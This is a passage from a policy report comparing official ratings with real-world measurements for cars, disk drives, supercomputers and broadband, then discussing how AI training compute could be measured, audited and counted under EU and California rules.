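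Throughout this period the laboratory test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). *From laboratory to road* (2014), an earlier report in the ICCT series, explains that the NEDC was not designed to measure average fuel use, and that manufacturers appeared to be taking advantage of the flexibility in its rules.

In 2017 the EU began replacing the NEDC with a more demanding test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). For cars registered in 2018, the average gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. The gap under the new test then grew to 11–12% for cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

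Those figures depend on volunteers. ICCT (2017) had called for official measurements on the road, and since 2021 new cars with engines have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance. *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) was the first to use the readings. Petrol cars averaged 7.89 litres per 100 km, equivalent to 180 grams of CO2 per km, which was 24% above their rating of 145. For petrol and diesel cars together, the gap was 21%.

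Díaz and colleagues found only 18% for the same registration year. They had readings from about 42% of that year's cars, compared with the Commission's 7%. Over 40% of the Commission's sample came from Ford's and Mercedes's main European companies, and its petrol and diesel cars were heavier than average. The 18% figure is therefore probably closer to the truth.

The gap for 2023 cars was 19%, based on meter readings. That suggests a slight increase since 2021, but the increase is too small to be sure of. Only 13% of the 2023 cars had sent in readings, and the gap would be 23% without an adjustment for the mix of models.

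Gaps also differ by manufacturer. Toyota's cars averaged 9% over their ratings, while Renault's and Fiat's averaged 26%. A Renault rated at 100 g/km would typically emit as much as a Toyota rated at 116, so a buyer can't rank two cars by their ratings when the ratings differ by less than that.

The gap has also made the EU's progress in cutting car emissions look greater than it was. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Most of the real reduction came from electric cars. Among cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

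American fuel labels have been much more accurate. The US Environmental Protection Agency adjusts laboratory results for ordinary driving, so the labels can be accurate without a perfect test. An ICCT press release, published by Sonnenseite as *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017), describes the consumer figures as a "very accurate picture" of average use.

### Plug-in hybrids

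A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery that its owner charges from the mains, or on its engine. Its rating combines two laboratory results:

rating = *U* × emissions with a charged battery + (1 − *U*) × emissions with a flat battery

*U* is the utility factor, the share of distance that regulators expect owners to drive with a charged battery. Suppose a car emits nothing on battery power and 160 g/km on its engine. With *U* at 85%, its rating is 24 g/km. If its owner drives only 40% of the distance on the battery, it emits 96 g/km, four times the rating. Raising *U* from 80% to 90% would halve the rating without any change to the car.

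Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 3.7 times their official values on the road, and those registered in 2023 about 5 times. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, found a ratio of 6 for 2024, based on 220,000 cars that emitted an average of 145 g/km and had an average rating of 24 g/km. The 2023 averages were 138 and 28 g/km, so most of the latest increase in the ratio came from lower ratings rather than higher emissions.

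The ratio of real to rated emissions exaggerates the problem with plug-in hybrids relative to other cars, because plug-in hybrids have such low ratings. In the Commission's 2021 data, their gap was 12 times that of petrol and diesel cars as a percentage, but only about 3 times in grams. Plug-in hybrids still emit less than ordinary cars, though T&E puts the difference at just 14%.

The EU planned to correct the utility factor in two steps, in 2025 and 2027, and the first went ahead. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* explains that a car emitting 145 g/km counts as 24 g/km towards its maker's legal target, which gave manufacturers good reason to resist the second step. It also reports that ACEA, the industry's European association, asked the EU to cancel that step.

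In late November 2026 the Commission postponed the second step until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. It said the delay would give manufacturers time to invest and encourage longer ranges (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission postponed the step even though it already had several years of readings showing that the ratings were too low.

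### Disk drives

Disk makers state reliability as a mean time to failure, often a million hours or more. The figure describes a population of drives, and nobody expects a single drive to last a million hours, which is 114 years. Dividing the 8,760 hours in a year by 1,000,000 gives an annual failure rate of 0.88%, or about 9 drives in every 1,000. A mean time of 1,500,000 hours gives 0.58%. Makers usually estimate the rate from short stress tests or the record of earlier products.

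Schroeder and Gibson's 2007 paper *Disk failures in the real world* compared these ratings with replacement records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing sites and internet companies. Customers replaced an average of 3.01% of drives a year, 3.4 times the highest rate on the data sheets. Among groups of drives within their expected five-year life, the annual rate ranged from 0.5% to 13.5%.

Some of the gap comes from different definitions of failure. Customers often replace a drive that seems slow or unreliable, and one maker reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of the drives returned to it. If the same share of the replaced drives in the study had nothing wrong with them, the average failure rate would be about 1.7%, still twice the rating. Stress tests also assume suitable temperatures and careful handling, which a busy data centre may not provide.

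A single failure rate also can't show how reliability changes as a drive ages. In the one system with five full years of records, replacements rose almost from the start, and by the fourth and fifth years they were 7 to 10 times what the data sheet implied. The industry had expected some early failures, then several steady years before drives wore out. A trade association had proposed quoting separate figures for different periods of a drive's life, but its last period, months 13 to 60, would have hidden the increase.

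The ratings weren't much use for ranking drives either. One site used expensive drives rated at 1.5 million hours and cheaper ones rated at 1 million. It replaced 3.0–3.7% of the expensive drives a year and 3.3% of the cheaper ones. Schroeder and Gibson suspect that operating conditions matter more than the type of drive. However, the site later replaced all 11,000 of the cheaper drives because of a faulty lubricant, and the study didn't count those replacements as failures.

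Backblaze, a cloud storage company, regularly publishes failure records for its own drives. In 2024 about 1.6% of its roughly 300,000 drives failed. Makers of data-centre drives now commonly quote a mean time between failures of 2.5 million hours, which implies that 0.35% fail each year. Backblaze's rate is about 4.5 times as high. The ratio may be smaller for new drives, because Backblaze still runs many older ones and counts as failures some that it removes before they fail completely. Even so, it seems that drives have become more reliable but their data sheets have not become more accurate.

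### Supercomputers

A supercomputer's theoretical peak is the same kind of number as an AI chip's rating. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the TOP500 list of the fastest machines, give LineShine in Shenzhen a peak of 2,736 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousand TFLOP/s). LineShine has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, so the listed peak is exactly 128 FLOPs per core per cycle.

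TOP500 ranks machines by a measured speed instead. Each machine's operators run the benchmark, High Performance Linpack, themselves. It solves a very large set of simultaneous equations in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine's run had 37.6 million unknowns. Solving *n* equations takes about ⅔*n*³ FLOPs, or 3.6 × 10^22 here, which the machine finished in about four and a half hours. The matrix alone would fill 11 million gigabytes of memory. Operators can choose the problem size that gives the best result. Large problems suit the hardware because the processors use each number many times after fetching it from memory.

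The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark resembles many scientific simulations more closely than Linpack does. Its matrix is mostly zeros. The processor does one multiplication and one addition with each nonzero number it fetches, so memory speed limits the result, as it does when an AI chip writes text for a single user. The table combines peaks and Linpack results from the TOP500 list with scores from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

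| Machine | Peak (petaflop/s) | Linpack | Share of peak | HPCG | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.00 | 0.80% |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.41 | 0.62% |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.00 | 3.0% |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% | 14.05 | 0.68% |
| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% | 5.61 | 0.28% |

These results date from June 2026, but ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that none of the top ten machines improved its Linpack score in the November list.

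El Capitan has a slightly higher peak than LineShine, but LineShine is about a fifth faster on Linpack. Linpack results can be just as misleading as a guide to HPCG results. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on Linpack but about a third as fast on HPCG. Fugaku dates from 2020 and is the oldest of the five machines, yet it achieves by far the largest share of its peak on HPCG. The designers of the newer machines have increased arithmetic speed much more than memory speed.

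Two machines with the same kind of chip have more similar results. El Capitan and HPC7, a newer machine owned by the Italian energy company Eni, both use AMD's MI300A. HPC7 has less than a third of El Capitan's Linpack speed, but each machine's HPCG result is about 1% of its Linpack result. A ratio measured on one machine can therefore be a good guide to another of the same design, though not to machines in general.

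TOP500 now publishes HPCG scores but still ranks machines by Linpack, and not every operator runs both. JUPITER Booster in Germany, fifth on the Linpack list, had not submitted an HPCG result by June. Another benchmark allows shorter number formats, as AI training does. LineShine reached 7,920 petaflop/s on that benchmark, nearly three times its 64-bit peak, but ranked only fourth, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026). LineShine has no separate chips for low-precision arithmetic.

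### Broadband in the United States

A broadband plan's rated speed is the one the company advertises. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, has checked advertised speeds since 2011 through its Measuring Broadband America programme. Volunteers in thousands of homes connect a device to their router by cable. The device times downloads from test servers, and the FCC compares the results from the busy evening hours with the advertised speed.

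The FCC's first report found that customers got an average of 87% of the advertised download speed at peak times. Fibre delivered 114%, cable 93% and DSL 82%. (DSL runs over telephone wires.) The average across all customers rose to 96% in the 2012 report and 101% in the 2014 one. In later reports, most large companies have met or exceeded their advertised speeds, and the exceptions have usually been DSL providers.

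The FCC names the companies in its results. In 2011 Cablevision, a cable company in the New York area, delivered little more than half its advertised speed in the evening, but a year later it delivered more than it advertised. Competitors can use these figures in their advertising, so a company with a bad result can lose customers.

Broadband companies can also close a gap between rated and measured values more easily than most manufacturers can. A line's speed limit is partly a setting in the company's equipment, so a company with spare capacity can sell a plan as 100 megabits per second and set the line to 110. A company without spare capacity can advertise a lower speed.

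The test still somewhat favors the companies. It leaves out the household's Wi-Fi, which is often the slowest part of the connection, and the companies know which homes are taking part because they confirm each volunteer's plan. A connection can also have a good average speed despite some slow evenings, so the FCC publishes a stricter measure that is often lower than the average, the speed that at least 80% of homes get at least 80% of the time during peak hours.

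### What separates small gaps from large ones

The last column of this table shows how many times worse the measured value was than the rating, so 1.0 means they matched.

| Product | Measured by | Result | Times worse than rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| US broadband, 2011 report | FCC | 87% of advertised speed | 1.15 |
| US broadband, 2014 report | FCC | 101% of advertised speed | 0.99 |
| Petrol and diesel cars, 2001, NEDC | Drivers | 4% more CO2 | 1.04 |
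| Petrol and diesel cars, 2016, NEDC | Drivers | 37% more CO2 | 1.37 |
| Petrol and diesel cars, 2018, WLTP | Drivers | 8% more CO2 | 1.08 |
| Petrol and diesel cars, 2023, WLTP | On-board meters | 19% more CO2 | 1.19 |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | On-board meters | 265% more CO2 | 3.7 |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2024 | On-board meters | 500% more CO2 | 6.0 |
| Disk drives, 2007 study | Customers' records | 3.01% replaced a year, rated 0.88% | 3.4 |
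| Disk drives, 2024 | Backblaze | about 1.6% failed, rated 0.35% | about 4.5 |
| LineShine, Linpack | Its operators | 80% of peak | 1.2 |
| LineShine, HPCG | Its operators | 0.80% of peak | 124 |
| Aurora, HPCG | Its operators | 0.28% of peak | 353 |

How closely a rated value matches the measured one seems to depend most on whether the use resembles the test. LineShine's operators ran both Linpack and HPCG on the same machine, and the HPCG result was a hundred times as far from the peak as the Linpack result. Petrol cars and plug-in hybrids, often from the same manufacturers, also go through the same official procedure, but a plug-in hybrid's rating depends heavily on a guess about how often its owner will charge it.

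The test's poor resemblance to real driving can't easily explain why the gap for ordinary cars grew from 4% to 37% while the test stayed the same. The EU's limits strengthened manufacturers' incentive to lower the official value. The gap began growing before those limits, so they can't be the whole cause, but car taxes and advertising already rewarded a low value. The disk makers' example shows that a rating can be far off even when no law depends on it.

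Broadband companies were under pressure too, but the gap between their rated and measured speeds closed, perhaps because the FCC published each company's measured speed. A company could therefore improve its standing by delivering faster service. The EU enforced limits on the rated value, so a carmaker could comply by lowering the rating, whether or not its cars burned less fuel. Two industries are weak evidence for a general rule, and faster lines were probably easier to provide than more efficient engines.

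Who runs the test matters less. Supercomputer operators test their own machines, yet their Linpack results are among the closest to the rating. In Europe, meters in millions of cars let regulators check laboratory results independently, but the gap for plug-in hybrids still grew every year from 2021 to 2024. The EU didn't begin correcting the utility factor until 2025. Independent measurement reveals a gap, but closing it requires someone to change the rating or attach a penalty to the measured value.

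None of these ratios can serve as a correction factor for AI. Even for supercomputers, whose ratings are calculated the same way as those of AI chips, the rated speed is 1.2 to 353 times the measured speed, depending on the machine and the task. These cases may also exaggerate how common large gaps are, since researchers are more likely to measure a product when they distrust its rating.

Each of these studies compares a rating with a measurement of the same quantity, such as grams of CO2 or failures per year. They are therefore relevant to peak ratings and training compute, which someone could in principle measure directly. They are much less useful for judging whether an accurate parameter count predicts what a model can do.

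## What correcting the figures by measurement would require

A developer with ordinary records of a training run could state the run's compute to within about 15%, while an outsider who has to guess the inputs is typically off by a factor of two. Most of the instruments already exist, since NVIDIA's chips contain the necessary counters and cluster software logs every job. But there is no binding rule for which work to count, and outsiders have no way to check the records. Even a corrected compute figure is a poor guide to capability until someone compares it with the test scores of recent models.

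### The correction and its errors

The corrected figure is a product:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × achieved throughput × share of the work that belongs to the model

(The 3,600 converts hours to seconds.)

Chip-hours come from the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs and logs when each job starts and stops. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's invoices provide a second record. Timing errors are tiny, and the bigger risk is an incomplete list of jobs, such as one that omits a late round of fine-tuning on another cluster.

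The operator can measure achieved throughput with the counters behind tensor FLOP utilization (TFU), which give a chip's speed as a share of its rating. In controlled tests, Pedersen and colleagues used these counters to predict true utilization to within 2 percentage points after correcting for padding. The counters miss arithmetic outside the tensor cores, but an H100's ordinary cores could add only about 6% to the total even at full speed. A 2-point error matters more on a slow cluster, because it is 5% of a 40% reading but 18% of an 11% reading like xAI's.

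The counters also don't record the number format, and the FP8 rating is twice the BF16 rating. So the developer has to work out the mix of formats from its training code or measure it with a profiling tool. Profilers can count the operations in each format, but they slow the program down, so developers use them for short samples.

The last factor, the share of the work, removes padding, repeated forward passes and anything else the chips did in those hours. Only the developer has the settings needed to calculate it.

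Take the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the tensor cores spend half their busy time in FP8 and half in BF16, so their average rating is 1,484 TFLOP/s, and TFU is 27%. Each chip then delivers about 400 TFLOP/s. If the developer repeats every forward pass to save memory and loses 3% to padding, 73% of the work belongs to the model:

7.2 million × 3,600 × 400 trillion × 0.73 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOPs

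The chips executed 1.04 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is above the EU's threshold, but the model's training needed only 7.6 × 10^24.

The next table gives the error in each input as a factor, so 1.10 means 10% too high or too low. The measured utilization error comes from Pedersen and colleagues' 2-point figure. The other measured errors are assumptions. One is that the developer knows the FP8 share to within 10 points. The guessed columns use the typical utilization range of 30–50% and assume the estimator can't tell whether that range applies to the BF16 or the FP8 rating.

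| Source of error | All measured | Only chip-hours known | All guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | exact | exact | 1.5 |
| Running time | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| Utilization | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Number formats | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Share of the work | 1.10 | not needed | not needed |
| Typical combined error | 1.15 | 1.54 | 2.05 |
| All errors in the same direction | 1.28 | 1.86 | 4.1 |

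(The 30–50% range describes MFU, which already leaves out repeated work, so the guessed columns don't need the share.) Independent errors partly cancel, and the typical combined error is:

combined error = exp(√(ln² *a* + ln² *b* + …))

where *a*, *b* and so on are the separate factors. With everything measured, the example run lies between 6.6 × 10^24 and 8.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, and it stays below 10^25 even if every error goes the same way. Someone who knew the chip-hours and guessed the middle of each remaining range would get 1.4 × 10^25.

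This budget covers ordinary errors but not blunders, such as the wrong formula behind the NVIDIA job that reported an MFU of 54%. Comparing the job's reported figure with its counter reading catches that error, because a model can't need more operations than the chips executed, and the reported figure was more than twice the reading. A developer trying to stay below a threshold would instead understate the model's share, so an auditor would look at the executed work that the developer left out. Repeating every forward pass, together with ordinary padding, can raise executed operations to about 1.4 times what the model needs, so a larger ratio would call for an explanation.

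### Which work counts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text, selected from 4 trillion that the developer generated with its own 300-billion-active-parameter model. In reinforcement learning, the new model then generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. The developer also repeats every forward pass during training.

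| Work | FLOPs | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Training on the attempts | 3.0 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Writing the attempts | 1.0 × 10^24 | probably counted | probably counted |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2.4 × 10^24 | counted | not mentioned |
| Repeated forward passes | 3.0 × 10^24 | optional | not mentioned |
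| Training the larger model, on 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^25 | optional | not mentioned |

The total is 1.2 × 10^25 under the EU guidelines without the optional items, about 1.0 × 10^25 under a narrow reading of California's law, and 4.2 × 10^25 with everything included. The choice of rule can matter far more than the 15% measurement error. Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty if the developer discards many of the model's attempts. If the model generated four tokens for every one it trained on, generating them would take more arithmetic than the training.

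A standard also has to specify active parameters for the factor-of-six rule and the chip's dense rating for the hardware method. How it should count operations at different numerical precisions depends on what the total is for. If one FP4 operation counts the same as one BF16 operation, the total is simple and doesn't depend on the chip. But it will also tend to grow as developers move to shorter formats, because the same chips can do more operations per second, though each one is less exact. US export rules weight a chip's speed by the length of the number format, but the EU and California don't do this for training compute.

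### The official rules

The most detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models. They let a provider estimate compute from its hardware, by counting operations, or by any other method, if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

The Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, it adds up the compute used for each. Providers may leave out public synthetic data, safety tests, failed experiments, the training of reward models (which score attempts in reinforcement learning), and the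 training of parent models used in distillation. The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the general rule clearly covers it.

All this applies when a provider checks whether its model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so the same document defines training compute in two ways.

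The annex doesn't define utilization or specify a dense rating, although its H100 example uses the dense 989 TFLOP/s. It has no formula for mixture-of-experts models. A footnote allows the factor-of-six rule for dense models whose parameter count is well above a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Nearly any language model would meet this condition, since a billion parameters is enough even for texts of a billion tokens. The Commission probably meant the model's width, which determines how much attention adds. By the one-twelfth ratio, a model with a width of 8,192 and a text length of a million tokens needs about 10 times as much arithmetic for attention as the rule counts in total.

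One of the Commission's worked examples shows the danger of guessing utilization. An unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs at an assumed 50% utilization. By the factor-of-six rule, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, while no other model in the annex used more than 36 trillion. If this model also used 36 trillion, the true total was 2.2 × 10^23 FLOPs and utilization was only 16%. Some of the hours may instead have gone to other work, such as running a larger model to teach this one. Either way, the hardware estimate would be about three times too high, far outside the 30% margin.

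The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the same compute threshold as the 2025 text, so the later dates are probably mistakes. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the provisions for general-purpose models still apply as planned.

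The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act allows the Commission to adopt a binding measurement method through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, and that would be the natural place to close the gaps.

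American state laws are binding but much vaguer. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law has no counting method or error margin, and its list of what developers must publish about a new model doesn't include training compute. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

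New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version also required more than $100 million in compute costs, and it separately covered models distilled from a frontier model. Lawmakers removed both tests and followed California's approach, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment simplified the law but removed the only provision in these laws that directly addressed distillation.

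### Standard tests

MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. In the June 2026 round, NVIDIA reported 2.02 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GB300 chips. That is 276 chip-hours, whereas DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on older H800s. Even if a GB300 is five times as fast as an H800, the benchmark covers about a two-thousandth of the real run. A test this short will rarely include a hardware failure, and it doesn't measure the hours a real project loses to restarts and debugging.

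Vendors also tune their software heavily for each test. For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA gained more than 8% by merging steps and removing the CPU from the training loop, 8% by running communication and computation at the same time, 5% by assigning tokens to experts faster, and 4% by dividing the layers more evenly among the chips. If these gains multiply, the tuned run is 27% faster. On a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, the first change alone made training 93% faster. Other developers can use many of these techniques, but few will tune their models as carefully.

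An MLPerf result is therefore more useful as a ceiling than as a typical value. An auditor would have good reason to doubt a developer's claim of much higher throughput for a similar model on the same chips. The results can't yet show how vendors compare on the newest models, because only NVIDIA's platform had entries for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B.

### Verifiable receipts

An operator reports its own counter readings, so a government that distrusts the operator gains little from them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware that would make such reports trustworthy. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret key the chip uses to sign its reports.

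Whenever a chip produced an intermediate result, the second processor would attach a signed receipt for the FLOPs used to produce it. Other processors would add their own receipts as the work continued, forming a chain that went back to the random numbers the model started from. The final receipt could give only an upper bound, such as "less than 10^25 FLOPs", without the exact total or any design details. A company could also prove that it had not done a large run by producing receipts for other work that accounted for all its chips' capacity.

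Adding up receipts can count the same work more than once. Suppose two chips start from the same weights, each improves them, and the cluster merges the results. Both receipts include all the earlier work, so their sum would count it twice. The error would double at every step and reach about a thousandfold after ten. To prevent this, the processors have to track where each contribution came from.

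A developer could also hide compute by generating text on unmonitored chips and presenting it as ordinary training text. Under the EU's rules, it should count the compute used to generate that text. Petrie and colleagues think such problems can probably be solved, but receipts would at least need to cover where the data came from.

The system was a proposal when Petrie and colleagues wrote about it in April 2025. Existing security features on AI chips could encrypt work and prove some facts about it, but not yet for jobs that spanned several chips. Petrie and colleagues expected a very secure version to take several years. Governments would also have to inspect how manufacturers make the enclosures and find any chips that lack them. Cruder versions that use seals, cameras and the network card that already connects each server to the others might come sooner. These could be enough for a domestic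 regulator that can send inspectors, and Petrie and colleagues accept that countries with enough mutual trust may not need the full system.

### What auditors could confirm

An evaluator inside a company could check far more than a receipt shows. The scheduler logs give the chip-hours, archived counter readings give the utilization, and the training code shows which operations the model requires. The evaluator could also pick a saved copy of the model at random, rerun the next hour of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. The weights wouldn't match exactly, because large clusters don't add numbers in the same order every time, but the speed and the loss should be close. Rerunning ten randomly chosen hours of a 30-day run would add 1.4% to its compute.

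Confirming that the records are complete is much harder. A company can rent chips from several suppliers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute that leading developers use from the compute they own. An auditor would need the suppliers' invoices as well as the company's own logs, and would then have to match the total with the listed jobs. Employees who know about a missing run can also report it.

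Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators includes measuring how much of its compute goes to training, experiments and serving customers. To find the compute behind any one model, the company would also have to divide the training share by model and assign synthetic data to the models that used it. The public would still depend on what the company lets evaluators publish, as it did with METR's assessment.

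The EU has legal powers that voluntary evaluators lack. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to supply information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

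The AI Office can request most of the inputs it would need to check a compute figure. A provider completing the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice states its training compute, number of training tokens and total parameters to two significant figures, along with its energy use and its method of measurement. The AI Office could then calculate compute both ways and compare the answers. Energy use is a third check. H100s running at their 700-watt limit for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours use about 5,000 megawatt-hours, plus whatever the cooling and other equipment need. A provider that reported this much energy but only 2 million H100-hours would be claiming 2,500 watts per chip.

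Providers need to report chip-days to only one significant figure, which loses much of the accuracy of good records. A provider with 149,000 chip-days could report 100,000, which is a third too low. A better form would ask for at least two significant figures, along with the TFU reading and the mix of number formats.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires providers who follow it to keep each version of the documentation until 10 years after the model's release and to protect it from unintended changes. An auditor could therefore consult the records in a later dispute.

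### Parameter counts

Parameter counts are easier to verify than compute figures because an auditor can count parameters directly in the weight files. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would show whether the developer had changed the files since the count. The auditor would also have to check that the model served to users runs on those files. A useful disclosure would give total and active parameter counts, state whether they include embeddings, and list any extra modules separately.

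The form has no field for active parameters, but the AI Office could estimate the number from another entry. Providers report the FLOPs their model uses on a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Each token takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter, so a model that uses 2 × 10^16 FLOPs on this task has about 100 billion active parameters. The calculation assumes that the provider counts the operations the model needs and that the texts are short enough for attention to add few FLOPs.

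Companies that build products on a model receive only a range for its total parameters, such as 100–500 billion or more than a trillion. Publishing even the range would settle some disagreements between outside estimates, such as Li's and Nikolić's for GPT-4.1, which fall into different ranges. The code encourages providers to consider publishing such information but doesn't require it.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

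Cost is the weakest objection for large developers. The counters need no changes to the training software, the scheduler already keeps its logs, and a developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a run can afford to archive the counter readings and logs. This would be a heavier burden for a small company or university, but a rough estimate is enough for a model far below any threshold. Cost is a stronger objection to the tamper-proof hardware, since someone would have to develop it and then fit it to very large numbers of chips.

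Developers have a stronger case on secrecy. Exact figures for compute, tokens and active parameters would reveal a great deal to competitors about how efficiently a company trains its models. But a regulator doesn't have to publish what it receives, and the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets. The public often needs only an upper limit, such as the one Anthropic disclosed for most of its 2026 models. If the exact figures stay secret, though, outside researchers can't check the regulator's work or improve their own estimates.

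Gaming is harder to address, because developers can exploit every exclusion. Under the EU's rules, a developer can use a large amount of compute to train a parent model, distill it into a smaller one and leave the parent's training out of the smaller model's total. In the example above, that removes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOPs. The parent might be subject to the rules itself, since the Commission also covers models that a company uses internally in ways essential to its products, but it isn't obvious that teaching another model counts as such a use. A developer could also publish its synthetic text and stop counting the compute used to generate it.

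Including the parent's compute in full would make a tiny model that learned from a frontier model count as a frontier model itself. A better solution is to report the parent's compute on a separate line and let the regulator decide how much it matters. Providers already have to describe the models that generated their synthetic data, so this would add little work.

### Calibrating compute against capability

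A compute figure with two significant digits looks far more informative than it is. Based on Ho and colleagues' slope, a twofold error in compute changes predicted capability by about 3 ECI points, and a 15% error changes it by about half a point. By comparison, OpenAI's o1 scored about 14 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two had the same pretraining loss. Measuring compute better therefore removes only a small part of the uncertainty in predicting what one model can do. It is mainly useful for deciding which side of a legal threshold a model is on and for studying how compute relates to capability across many models.

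Those studies depend on accurate figures because errors don't always average out. If outsiders consistently overestimate the compute of the most efficient developers, as they may have done with Anthropic, they will underestimate how fast training methods are improving. A regulator with audited totals for even ten or twenty recent models could avoid this bias. It could plot the models' training compute against their scores on current tests, with a separate line for models that reason before answering, and see what capability its compute threshold now corresponds to.

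The regulator would have to repeat the exercise often. These are the times it takes for better methods to halve the compute needed for a given capability:

| Yearly saving in compute | Time to halve the compute needed |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| 9-fold | 3.8 months |

At the central rate of sixfold a year, methods improve by 15% in about four weeks, so the link between compute and capability soon drifts by more than the error in a careful measurement. Keeping the drift within a factor of two would take two or three recalibrations a year. California's annual review would allow a three- to ninefold drift between reviews, and the state legislature would then have to act on the recommendations. The European Commission must adjust its threshold when technology makes this necessary, but it has no fixed schedule. Regulators can collect accurate readings for years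 without correcting a rating, as happened with the meters in European cars, so a law that relies on compute should set a date for each recalibration in advance.
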